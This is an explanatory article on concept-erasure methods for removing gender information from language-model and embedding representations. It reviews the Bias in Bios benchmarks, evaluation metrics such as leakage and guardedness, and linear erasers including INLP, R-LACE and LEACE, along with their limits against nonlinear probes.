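# Removing a concept such as gender from learned representations, and data-based baselines for it

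## What does it mean to remove gender from a representation?

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for deleting one property, such as a person's gender, from the numbers a neural network computes about an input, while keeping those numbers useful for everything else. Most of the work deals with language and image models, which pick up gender whether or not the task calls for it. For example, when a model reads a biography to identify the person's job, a second program could usually work out from the model's numbers whether the person is a man or a woman.

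These numbers are the model's *representation* of the input. A network works in layers, and each layer turns the text into lists of numbers, called vectors. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) used vectors with between 768 and 5,376 entries, depending on the model. A language model produces one vector for each word or piece of a word. To get a single vector for a whole biography, researchers either average them or take the one at a special marker that stands for the full text.

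No entry in such a vector is labeled "gender", so researchers test for gender by training a *probe*, a classifier that predicts some property from a model's representations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). They compute vectors for a few thousand biographies whose subjects' gender they know, train a small classifier to predict gender from those vectors, and test it on other biographies. If the probe gets 95% right where guessing would get 50%, the vectors contain gender in a form that this kind of probe can use.

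The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each entry of a vector x by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b, which gives the score w · x + b, where w is the list of weights. The weights define a direction in the space of vectors, and the score depends only on how far along that direction a biography lies. When a linear probe predicts gender well, it makes sense to say that gender lies along a direction. Suppose the vectors had only two entries, and that women's biographies averaged (3, 1) and men's (1, 1). Gender would then lie along the first axis. Setting the first entry to 2 for everybody would remove gender, and if the second entry encoded profession, that information would remain. Real vectors rarely separate the two this way. If nurses also have higher values than professors on the first entry, setting it to 2 removes some of the information about profession as well.

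An *eraser* is any function that edits vectors so that probes can no longer predict the concept from them. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) cites interpretability research in which networks store features in linear subspaces, meaning along one or a few directions, as a sign that simple linear edits may be enough. This is a working assumption, and nonlinear probes cast considerable doubt on it.

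### Why anyone would want to remove it

One reason to remove gender from a representation is fairness. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained a simple classifier to recognise people's occupations from their online biographies, a task that recruiters might well automate. It correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would make an existing imbalance worse. Erasure is attractive because if a vector contains no information about gender, nothing computed from that vector alone can depend on gender. An engineer who could guarantee this would not have to inspect or retrain any model that uses the vector.

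The other reason to remove gender is to learn what a model uses it for. Researchers delete the concept, run the rest of the network on the edited vectors and see which outputs change. A probe can't show this, because a vector can contain information that the network doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues found this mismatch for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in the language model BERT. Erasing the part of speech hurt the model's word predictions most at layer 11, whereas in earlier work probes predicted parts of speech most accurately from earlier layers.

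These purposes require somewhat different things. Someone who screens job applications mostly cares about the final decisions and can accept some side effects if accuracy stays high enough. Someone who studies a model needs the edit to change only gender, because otherwise they can't tell which change produced the new output.

### Acting on the representation or on the data

Researchers can try to remove gender in two ways. *Targeted methods* act inside the model, on chosen directions or features of the representation. They include erasers and SHIFT, a procedure in which a person looks through the features a classifier uses and switches off the irrelevant ones. *Data-based baselines* instead change the examples, for instance by deleting "she" and "he", swapping gendered words, or balancing the number of men and women in each profession. These baselines usually require fewer resources and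 are easier to explain, so a targeted method is worth using only if it improves on them in some other way.

Neither route is meant to make a model forget facts. A language model can still answer questions about Marie Curie after a successful removal. Only the vectors that go into the task lose information about the gender of the person described.

### The Bias in Bios dataset

Much of the evidence comes from Bias in Bios, a dataset De-Arteaga and colleagues built for their study of the same name. They searched sixteen snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from 2014 to 2018, for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. After removing duplicates, they had 397,340 English biographies from the 28 most frequent occupations. Professors are the largest group, with 118,400 biographies, and rappers the smallest, with 1,406. The median length is 72 tokens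 (roughly, words or punctuation marks). The first sentence states the occupation, so the classifier has to predict it from only the text that follows.

The gender labels come from pronouns. People tend to write their online biographies in the third person, so "she" or "he" gives a gender label that the subject probably chose. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that they cannot be sure the subjects wrote the texts themselves, and that a binary label leaves out people who don't fit it. The "gender" that an eraser targets in these experiments is therefore the gender a biography expresses through its pronouns, which is unusually easy to find in a text.

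Gender and profession are strongly correlated in the dataset. According to *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (2023), 91% of the nurses are women and 85% of the surgeons are men. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still lists the dataset as one of three standard benchmarks for erasure.

### Nurses and professors

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, made a harder version by keeping only two professions. Their training set contains only male professors and female nurses. This is an extreme case of *confounded data*, because gender predicts the label perfectly. A classifier can get every training example right by learning profession, gender or a mixture of the two. The test set is *balanced*, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so gender no longer predicts the label.

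They then trained a linear classifier on the averaged vectors of Pythia-70M, a small language model. On the balanced set, it named the right profession for 61.9% of people, but its outputs matched the gender labels for 87.4%, so it was mostly classifying by gender. Because the four groups are equally large, these figures imply that the classifier was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, and about 24.5% of the time on female professors and male nurses.

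For comparison, an *oracle classifier* trained on balanced data predicted profession with 93.0% accuracy. Its outputs matched gender 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The oracle uses labels that the other methods do not, so it serves as an upper reference point.

The same idea has milder and broader versions. *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* describes one with five medical professions, in which all the psychologists and nurses are women and all the surgeons, dentists and physicians are men. The nurse-and-professor pair is also still in use. For example, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to three language models.

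### How to score a removal

Whether gender is "gone" depends on what one measures, and the usual measures can disagree badly.

*Leakage* is how much better than chance a newly trained probe predicts the concept after removal. Avitan and colleagues define it as the new probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the larger class. If 60% of the test biographies are men's and the probe gets 63% right, the leakage is 3 percentage points. Leakage can be slightly negative, so they rank methods by its absolute value. Other papers report the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen woman's biography a higher "woman" score than a randomly chosen man's. Chance is an AUROC of 0.5, whatever the mix of men and women.

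Leakage is a measurement with one particular probe, and a cleverer probe might find more. *Guardedness* is the corresponding guarantee. A representation X guards a concept Z against a family of classifiers if the best member of that family does no better than a constant guess:

lowest expected loss of any classifier f(X) in the family = lowest expected loss of any constant guess

The "loss" is the penalty for wrong predictions that a classifier is trained to minimise. *Linear guardedness* means that the equation holds for all linear classifiers and all convex losses, which include the usual ones. Belrose and colleagues proved that it holds exactly when the average vector is the same for every group, here women and men.

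The choice of family matters a lot. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a two-way classifier trained on guarded vectors cannot leak the concept through its predictions. With many classes, the predictions can reveal the concept, possibly completely. Many-class tasks do arise in practice, such as Bias in Bios, which has 28 professions.

*Surgicality* is how little the removal damages everything else in the representation. Researchers measure it by training a probe for a control concept before and after the removal and taking the difference in accuracy. For gender in Bias in Bios, Avitan and colleagues use profession as the control, and they note that the score covers only the controls someone thought to test. Poor surgicality can seriously mislead an interpretability study. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from every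 layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. With an older and cruder eraser it rose to 3.24, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. A study that used only the cruder eraser would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

*Worst-group accuracy* measures performance on the task itself. It is the classifier's lowest accuracy across four groups (male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses). It shows when the classifier gets a small group almost entirely wrong, which an average can hide. The biased classifier above scored 24.4% and the oracle 91.9%.

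The *true-positive-rate gap* compares the genders within one profession:

gap = share of female surgeons recognised as surgeons − share of male surgeons recognised as surgeons

With the figures given earlier, the gap is 54.5 − 71 = −16.5 percentage points. To get one number for all 28 professions, researchers square the gaps, average them and take the square root.

*Fidelity* is how closely an intervention reproduces the effect of changing gender, and nothing else, in the input. Suppose a classifier gives a biography a 70% probability of being a nurse's, and the probability falls to 55% when someone rewrites the biography with the other gender. An intervention on the vectors is faithful if it also brings the probability to about 55%. If it brings the probability to 30%, it has changed something more than gender, even if no probe can predict gender from the vectors afterwards.

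It is hard to say what a real change of gender would be. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies, swapped the other gendered words, and counted how many predictions changed. Predictions changed for 5.5% of the biographies with a classifier that uses only which words occur, 12.2% with one that averages word vectors, and 4.6% with a recurrent neural network. They noted that this shows what the classifier would predict if the biography had used the other gender's words. It doesn't show what the classifier would predict if the person had been of the other gender, because that person might have written a different biography.

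The table below uses invented numbers to show how much these scores can differ. It assumes the nurse-and-professor test set, where chance accuracy is 50% and a profession probe scores 93% before any removal. The leakage column uses a linear probe. The last two columns describe a nonlinear profession classifier trained on the confounded data after each treatment.

| Invented method | Leakage (points) | Change in profession probe (points) | Worst-group accuracy | Gap for nurses, women minus men (points) |
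|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt eraser | 1 | −25 | 64% | +2 |
| Light edit | 35 | −1 | 90% | +2 |
| Linear-only eraser | 1 | −1 | 55% | +40 |

The blunt eraser hides gender by destroying useful information in the vectors. In the extreme case, replacing every vector with zeros would reduce leakage to exactly zero. The light edit leaves gender easy to detect, but the classifier happens not to use it. That would satisfy an employer but be useless to anyone who wanted gender to be unreadable. The linear-only eraser does very well in the first two columns, but the nonlinear classifier still detects gender and relies on it.

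The same thing happens in a milder form with real data. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for Bias in Bios until linear probes could predict it no better than chance. The overall true-positive-rate gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, reversing most of the reduction even though gender was still linearly unreadable.

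### How to test an eraser

A fair test of leakage goes roughly like this:

1. Fit the eraser on one part of the data.
2. Apply it, unchanged, to examples that played no part in the fitting.
3. Train a new probe on some of these edited examples.
4. Score the probe on the remaining ones and compare the result with the majority-class rate.

The probe has to be retrained after erasure because the eraser might move the gender information elsewhere in the vector. A retrained probe would find it there, but the old one, which was fitted to the original location, would miss it.

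The majority-class rate is a sensible floor for a gender probe's accuracy when the data are balanced, but it is too low for the full Bias in Bios. *TaCo* (2023) reports that someone who knows only a person's occupation can guess their gender with 62% accuracy. If the vectors keep all their information about profession, a probe can therefore reach at least 62%, even if they contain no other information about gender. An eraser that lowers the probe's accuracy below 62% must have removed some of the information about profession. De-Arteaga and colleagues avoided this problem by training their gender probe on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 professions, so that guessing from profession alone gives only 50% accuracy.

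The make-up of the test set also affects measured bias. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) compares one classifier's results on three test sets: the original, one balanced by dropping biographies, and one balanced by repeating them. The classifier looked less biased on the set with repeated biographies than on the original. On the set with dropped biographies, one bias measure was lower than on the original and another was higher. Two papers can therefore report different results for the same method just because their test sets were balanced differently.

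Testing an eraser on the data used to fit it can make the erasure look more complete than it is. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the linear eraser LEACE to four image models' representations of celebrity photographs labeled for attributes such as smiling. A linear probe trained and scored on the eraser's own fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 every time, so by that test the erasure was perfect. Linear probes trained on photographs of other people and scored on a third set reached 0.538 to 0.554 on average, depending on the model. Small nonlinear networks reached 0.863 to 0.903.

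The probe was bound to get exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. LEACE edits the vectors so that the groups have identical averages there, and the best a linear probe can then do in training is give everyone the same score. Running the probe on that data only checks that the eraser was computed correctly. Sample averages never quite match those of the population, so a small difference between the groups remains on new photographs, and a fresh probe can pick it up. He et al. calculate that, for a strong enough concept, the squared size of this difference grows with the number of entries in the vector and shrinks with the number of fitting examples. With 768-entry vectors, an eraser fitted on a hundred biographies will leave a much larger difference than one fitted on a hundred thousand.

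## How do linear methods delete a concept?

A linear eraser edits every vector with the same matrix multiplication. In the simplest case, it flattens the vectors along one direction. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points in the concept's direction. The edited vector is then

r(x) = x − (u · x) u

The number u · x measures how far x extends along u, and the formula subtracts that much of u from x. Afterwards, every vector's position along u is zero, and the part of it at right angles to u is unchanged. In the earlier two-entry example, where gender lay along the first axis, u is (1, 0) and the edit sets the first entry to zero in every vector. Mathematicians call this an orthogonal projection.

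Choosing u is much harder than applying the formula, and most of the progress between 2016 and 2023 came from choosing it better.

### Projecting out "she minus he"

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word embeddings in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*. Word embeddings are an older kind of representation that gives each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Their main embedding was trained on Google News articles and had 300 numbers per word. Subtracting one word's vector from another's often captures how the two words are related. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", so arithmetic on the vectors can answer "man is to king as woman is to what?" The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

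The vector for "she" minus the vector for "he" gives an estimate of the gender direction, but a single pair is noisy because words have other uses ("man" can be a verb or an exclamation). Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs, including woman and man, daughter and son, and Mary and John. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to the ten differences. One direction accounted for most of the variation, and they used it as u.

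The method keeps the gender component of words such as "queen" and "sister", which are about gender by definition. A classifier trained on 218 such words extended the list to 6,449 in a vocabulary of three million. The method treats the remaining words as neutral, projects the gender direction u out of their vectors, and rescales each result to length 1. It then adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that their vectors are identical except for equal and opposite gender components. As a result, "babysit" is equally far from both.

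Ten American crowd workers rated each of 150 word pairs that the embedding treated as analogous to "she" and "he". A majority of the workers judged 19% of the pairs to be stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it. The edited embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points, so the edit seemed to do almost no damage to the embedding.

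The projection also removed much less than it seemed to. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) pointed out in *Lipstick on a Pig* that it changes a neutral word's distance to "she" and "he" but hardly changes its distance to other neutral words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such indirect associations and gave an example in which their edit weakened them, but they did not measure how many remained.

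Gonen and Goldberg measured how much gender information remained in the word vectors after the edit. They took the 500 words that had leaned most toward women before the edit and the 500 that had leaned most toward men, and clustered their edited vectors without using gender labels. The two clusters matched the original leanings of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. They also trained a classifier on the edited vectors of 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It recovered the original leaning with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% before the edit. Accuracy was 96.53% for a rival method, which trains the embedding from scratch so that gender collects in the last entry and can be dropped.

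That classifier was nonlinear, but linear classifiers can also recover gender after this kind of projection. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed ten hand-picked directions, one for each of the ten word pairs, from another embedding called GloVe. A linear classifier still identified the words' gender leaning with 80.7% accuracy. Word pairs that come easily to mind evidently capture only a small part of what an embedding encodes about gender.

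### Learning the directions from data

Ravfogel and colleagues proposed letting a classifier find the directions instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Call its weights w.
2. Project every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which w gives a score of zero: x becomes x − (w · x / w · w) w. The classifier now gives everybody the same score, so it is useless.
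3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and project again. Stop when a new classifier can't beat the majority-class rate.

Each new w is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so n rounds delete n dimensions. The sequence amounts to a single orthogonal projection, which a user can store as a matrix and apply to new vectors.

A linear classifier originally identified the gender leaning of GloVe word vectors with 100% accuracy. Removing ten hand-picked directions lowered its accuracy to 80.7%, while removing ten learned directions, one per round, lowered it to 54.4%. Both methods removed the same number of dimensions, so the larger drop came from learning the directions. After 35 rounds, accuracy was 49.3%.

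Ravfogel and colleagues then applied INLP to BERT's vectors for Bias in Bios. They noticed that an erasure method can hide gender across a whole dataset but leave it detectable within one profession, such as nursing. So in each round they trained the gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. After 300 rounds, the overall gender gap in true-positive rate had fallen from 0.184 to 0.095, and profession accuracy had fallen from 80.9% to 75.2%. In a separate test on tweets, accuracy fell more when the concept and the task label were strongly correlated.

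Three hundred directions is a lot to delete for one concept. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds" of directions, but later work showed that this was wrong, at least for linear probes.

### Why one round removes so little

Two years later, *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) compared INLP with R-LACE, a new method that chooses its direction differently. A linear probe identified gender from BERT's biography vectors with 99.32% accuracy. Removing one INLP direction reduced this only to 98.98%, while removing one R-LACE direction reduced it to 52.48%, about the accuracy of always guessing the larger group.

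The language model GPT-2 shows the same contrast. In vectors from about halfway through the network, deleting one classifier direction lowered a probe's accuracy from 95% to 90% and barely changed the model's output. Deleting one R-LACE direction lowered the accuracy to about 50%, and the model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" fitted better. In both models, deleting a single direction can be enough, but INLP's first classifier does not find that direction.

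The best direction for predicting gender is usually not the best one to delete. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) explains this for the support vector machine, the kind of linear classifier that INLP mostly used. A support vector machine finds the direction with the widest gap between the two groups. That direction depends only on the points at the edges where the groups face each other, so the points further inside, usually the great majority, have no influence on it. Removing the direction guarantees that no linear classifier can predict gender perfectly any more, but one may still be right nearly all the time.

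An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the vectors have two entries:

| | Women's average | Men's average | Typical spread within a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Second entry | 3 | −3 | 2 |

The first entry separates the groups almost without error, so a good classifier relies nearly entirely on it, and INLP deletes it. The second entry is untouched, and if its values follow a bell curve, a new classifier can use it to classify about 93% of cases correctly. INLP therefore needs a second round, which deletes the second entry too and leaves nothing of these two-entry vectors.

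If we instead delete the direction from the men's average to the women's, which is (2, 6), both averages move to (0, 0), and a linear classifier can no longer tell the groups apart. One dimension remains, along with whatever else it encodes.

Suppose the predictor is a linear regression, which fits a number to each label. Let c be the list of covariances between the entries of x and gender, and Σ the table of covariances among the entries themselves. The weights that predict gender best are Σ⁻¹c. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ favors entries with little noise, which helps prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues proved in the R-LACE paper that the direction to delete is instead c. In the example, the best weights favor the first entry by about 133 to 1, whereas c favors the second by 3 to 1.

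Haghighatkhah and colleagues introduced *mean projection*, which computes the average vector for each group and projects out the difference between them. On GloVe, one such projection reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to get there. The single projection also disturbed the embedding less. Among the three nearest neighbors of 40 randomly chosen words (120 neighbors in all), mean projection changed 8, and 35 rounds of INLP changed 43.

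One result did seem to favor INLP's extra rounds. After INLP, the similarities between GloVe vectors matched human judgments of word similarity better, with the correlation rising from 0.373 to 0.489. Mean projection raised it only to 0.385. To test whether INLP's larger gain came from removing subtler traces of gender, Haghighatkhah and colleagues deleted 35 random directions instead, which raised the correlation to 0.447 on average. Mean projection followed by deleting 34 random directions raised it to 0.478. Most of INLP's improvement therefore came from having fewer dimensions, whatever they encoded. Researchers who delete dozens of directions in other studies could likewise mistake this effect for a result of removing the concept.

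### R-LACE: a game between a projection and a classifier

INLP asks which direction a classifier would use and deletes it. R-LACE looks directly for the deletion that leaves classifiers worst off. Ravfogel and colleagues set this up as a minimax game, in which two players pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

min over θ, max over A, of the sum of loss(zₙ, θ · Axₙ)

Here zₙ is the gender label of person n, and xₙ is that person's vector. The first player chooses the weights θ of a linear gender classifier to minimize its loss. The second chooses A, an orthogonal projection that deletes a fixed number of dimensions, to maximize that loss. At the solution, the classifier has the lowest loss possible under that projection, so a newly trained linear probe cannot do better.

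For linear regression, the game has an exact solution, which is to delete c. For classification, Ravfogel and colleagues found no such formula and had to search step by step. The average of two projections is generally not a projection, so a search that moves gradually from one projection to another passes through matrices that are not projections. They therefore enlarged the search set to include all such averages. Each round improves the classifier a little while the projection stays fixed, changes the projection a little to hurt the classifier, and moves the result back to the nearest point in the enlarged set. In practice, the search ended close to a proper projection.

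The table gives their results for BERT's biography vectors, which they first compressed to 300 entries. In each case they refitted the profession classifier after the edit.

| Directions removed | Gender probe accuracy | Profession accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 79.14% | 0.145 |
| 1 by INLP | 98.98% | 79.09% | 0.137 |
| 100 by INLP | 53.21% | 71.94% | 0.099 |
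| 1 by R-LACE | 52.48% | 78.86% | 0.109 |
| 100 by R-LACE | 52.77% | 77.28% | 0.102 |

Removing one direction with R-LACE hid gender as well as removing a hundred with INLP, and it lowered profession accuracy by 0.3 points instead of 7.2. The fairness gap between women and men fell by only about a quarter, even though the probe could only guess gender, so a classifier can apparently treat women and men differently even when gender can't be read linearly from the representation. Both methods barely changed the gap on a version of BERT that Ravfogel and colleagues had trained further on the profession task.

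Restricting the method to projections is useful. A common alternative is to train the whole network against a gender classifier, so that the network learns vectors on which that classifier fails. When Ravfogel and colleagues tried this as a baseline, the classifier used in training fell to near chance, but newly trained ones recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy. A network with millions of adjustable weights can learn to make one particular classifier fail without removing the information.

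"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" also applies R-LACE to the raw pixels of face photographs, where its effect is visible. Removing "glasses" added something like dark glasses to every face. This meets the method's goal of making the groups alike, because a classifier can't tell who really wears glasses if everybody appears to. The objective doesn't require the result to look like a person without the property.

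### LEACE: an exact formula

R-LACE's search takes time and isn't guaranteed to find the best answer. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure) replaces the search with a formula, which is based on the earlier theorem that linear guardedness is equivalent to equal group averages.

Suppose first that the average vectors for women and men are equal. The theorem concerns convex losses, for which a linear classifier's average loss over a group is never lower than its loss at the group's average vector (Jensen's inequality). Replacing each person's vector with their group's average therefore cannot raise the classifier's loss. Since the two averages are equal, everybody now has the same vector and gets the same score. So no linear classifier can do better on the real vectors than the best constant guess.

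Now suppose that no linear classifier beats a constant guess, and take logistic regression as the classifier. Let z be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let p be the share of women. The best constant guess gives everybody a probability p of being a woman. If a small change in the weights could reduce the loss from there, the constant guess would not be the best. So the slope of the loss, which is the average of (p − z)x, must be zero. That average is minus the covariance between x and z, and a line of algebra gives

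Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p)(μ_women − μ_men)

where the μ's are the group averages. If the covariance is zero, the averages are equal. Linear guardedness, equal averages and zero covariance are therefore three descriptions of one condition.

A linear eraser has the form r(x) = Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. If Σ_XZ is the table of covariances between the entries of x and the concept labels, the covariances after the edit are AΣ_XZ, so the eraser works exactly when AΣ_XZ = 0. For gender, A must send Δ, the difference between the women's and the men's averages, to zero. Mean projection does this, so it always had the guarantee, though nobody had proved it in this form.

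Many other matrices also send Δ to zero. Belrose and colleagues chose the one that changes the vectors least, in the sense that the average squared distance between x and r(x) is as small as possible. The answer is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the average vector E[x], which centers the data at zero. The *whitening* matrix W then rescales the centered data so that every direction has the same variance and different directions are uncorrelated. P projects the result onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, which keeps only the part correlated with gender. W⁺ undoes the whitening, giving the gender-related part of x in its original units. Finally, the formula subtracts this part from x.

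For a two-valued concept such as gender, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − s(x)Δ, where s(x) = Δ · Σ⁺(x − E[x]) / (Δ · Σ⁺Δ)

Σ is again the covariance table of x, and Σ⁺ is its inverse, or the nearest equivalent if Σ has no inverse. The score s(x) uses the weights of the best linear regression for gender. INLP and mean projection each use a single direction both to measure how much gender a vector contains and to move the vector. INLP uses a classifier's direction, and mean projection uses Δ. LEACE measures with the regression weights and moves the vector along Δ.

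The benefit is clearest in a small example from Belrose and colleagues. It has four equally common vectors, each with a first entry of 1 or −1 that is unrelated to the concept. The concept label is also 1 or −1, and the second entry is the sum of the first entry and the label.

| Concept label | Original vector | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
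| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both edits hide the concept completely. The average difference lies along the second entry, so mean projection sets that entry to zero. The first entry predicts part of the second, and LEACE keeps that part. Its average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for mean projection.

The guarantee fixes only the direction that A must send to zero, so the surface on which the vectors end up is open to choice. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest place on a given surface, but LEACE can make a smaller edit by choosing the surface to suit the data. This generally makes its projection slanted, or *oblique*. Belrose and colleagues also proved that the same edit is the smallest however the directions are weighted in the squared distance, so a user does not have to decide which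 directions matter more.

LEACE also differs from moving each group's average to the overall average, which subtracts one fixed vector from all the women's vectors and another from all the men's. That edit changes the vectors even less than LEACE does, and Belrose and colleagues describe it as a version of LEACE for people who have the labels. But applying it requires knowing each person's gender. Ordinary LEACE needs labels only for fitting. Afterwards it uses each new vector to calculate how far to move that vector.

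LEACE's change is the smallest only in distance, and a small change can still remove useful information. If most nurses in the data are women, Δ also contains some of the average difference between nurses and other people, and LEACE subtracts that too.

Belrose and colleagues tested the LEACE formula on BERT's biography vectors in 2023. LEACE was the only method to bring gender probes to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but took about a hundred times as long. The true-positive-rate gap narrowed, as described earlier, and the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392, so the remaining errors followed the stereotypes much less closely.

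LEACE deletes fewer dimensions than INLP, and the difference is larger for concepts with many values. To erase part of speech, which had 18 values, LEACE deleted 17 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360, and parts of speech could still be predicted better than chance. Because LEACE deletes so few dimensions, researchers can erase a concept at every layer of a network to test what the network relies on.

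Unlike orthogonal projections, oblique ones can make vectors longer. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer, the vectors in some models grew until the computation broke down. They fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection wherever LEACE increased the total variance, which keeps the guarantee but makes the edit larger than the minimum.

LEACE has since become a natural reference point for linear erasure because no other linear edit can give the same guarantee with a smaller average change. For example, He and colleagues chose it for their 2026 tests.

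### What linear guardedness leaves open

The guarantee is about loss, so a linear rule can still predict the concept accurately. Suppose that after an edit each vector is a single number, with 90% of women at 1 and 10% at −9, and 90% of men at −1 and 10% at 9. Both groups average zero, so the numbers are linearly guarded, and logistic regression will give them zero weight. But the rule "above zero means woman" is right 90% of the time. Training doesn't find this rule because the few people it misclassifies are so far from zero that the penalty for them cancels the gain from everyone else.

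Haghighatkhah and colleagues had worried about this kind of outlier, so they proposed an alternative to mean projection that replaces the average with a multidimensional median, which a few extreme points cannot shift far. They proved that this method guarantees a minimum number of misclassifications, but computing the median takes a great deal of computation for vectors with hundreds of entries. Mean projection worked well on real embeddings, so they recommended it instead.

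A second limitation is that LEACE equalizes the average of any linear score only between women and men overall. The averages for female surgeons and male surgeons can still differ, and the true-positive-rate gap for surgeons compares those two groups. This helps explain why the gap in the BERT experiment widened again when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier.

How much a later classifier can reveal about gender also depends on how many answers it can choose from. A linear classifier with only two possible answers, such as nurse and professor, divides the vectors with one flat boundary. Guessing a person's gender from its answer amounts to using that boundary as a linear gender classifier, so if no linear classifier can predict gender from the vectors, the answer reveals nothing about it. This is the idea behind the two-class theorem in *Log-linear Guardedness and its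 Implications*.

The theorem assumes that gender is unpredictable even for classifiers that can output only two fixed probabilities. Scoring such classifiers is close to counting their right and wrong answers. Equal averages don't guarantee this unpredictability. In the example with the outliers, a profession classifier with its boundary at zero would reveal gender for 90% of people.

With more than two classes, the protection can fail completely. Suppose that after erasure women's vectors lie around (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in equal numbers, and men's around (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. A classifier for four professions, one for each corner, computes four linear scores and picks the profession with the highest. No single score reveals gender, but the chosen profession identifies the corner and therefore the gender.

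*Log-linear Guardedness* extends this to any data that flat boundaries divide into regions, each containing only one gender. Such data always has a many-class linear classifier whose predictions reveal gender almost perfectly. The theorem proves only that this classifier exists. Ordinary training on professions might never produce it, and real biographies don't divide this cleanly. Still, several earlier papers relied on the argument that a final linear layer can't recover the concept because it is linear. The theorem refutes that argument, which fails because picking the largest of the layer's linear scores is a nonlinear step.

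The same four corners show why later layers may still be able to use a concept that was linearly erased in the middle of a network. Multiplying the two entries gives a positive number for every woman and a negative one for every man, and the later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they can compute something equivalent. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advise using linear erasers only on vectors that go straight into a linear classifier, such as those at the last layer of a network. In their own tests on GloVe, a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP.

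## Can a concept be hidden from nonlinear classifiers too?

Current methods can bring nonlinear gender probes close to chance, but they usually remove some other information from the vectors too. No method guarantees near-chance accuracy on real data. Linear erasers leave nonlinear probes well above chance because they equalize only the groups' averages, and two groups with the same average can still be distributed very differently.

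Suppose that after a linear erasure each biography is represented by a single number. The numbers for women and men both follow bell curves centered on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for women and 3 for men. The averages are equal, so a linear probe learns nothing about gender. But numbers far from 0 mostly belong to men. A classifier that predicts "woman" for numbers within 1.57 of 0 and "man" otherwise is right for 88% of women and 60% of men, or 74% overall if the groups are equally large.

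Vectors with many entries make this much easier, because small differences in spread add up. If a vector has 100 independent entries, each with a standard deviation of 1 for women and 1.5 for men, its squared length is about 100 for women and 225 for men. A cutoff of 138 then classifies more than 99% of people correctly. A small neural network can learn to approximate squared length, but a linear classifier can't.

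An eraser can also reduce the difference in spread between the groups. Avitan and colleagues tested CovMatch, which projects out the two directions that contribute most to the difference between the groups' covariances. On 39 combinations of language model and concept, nonlinear probes scored an average of 18.6 points above chance after LEACE, and 8.9 points after LEACE followed by CovMatch. So differences in spread account for much, but not all, of what nonlinear probes still detect after LEACE. To hide gender from every classifier, an eraser has to make the two groups' whole distributions the same, which makes the edited vectors statistically independent of gender.

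### Earlier attempts

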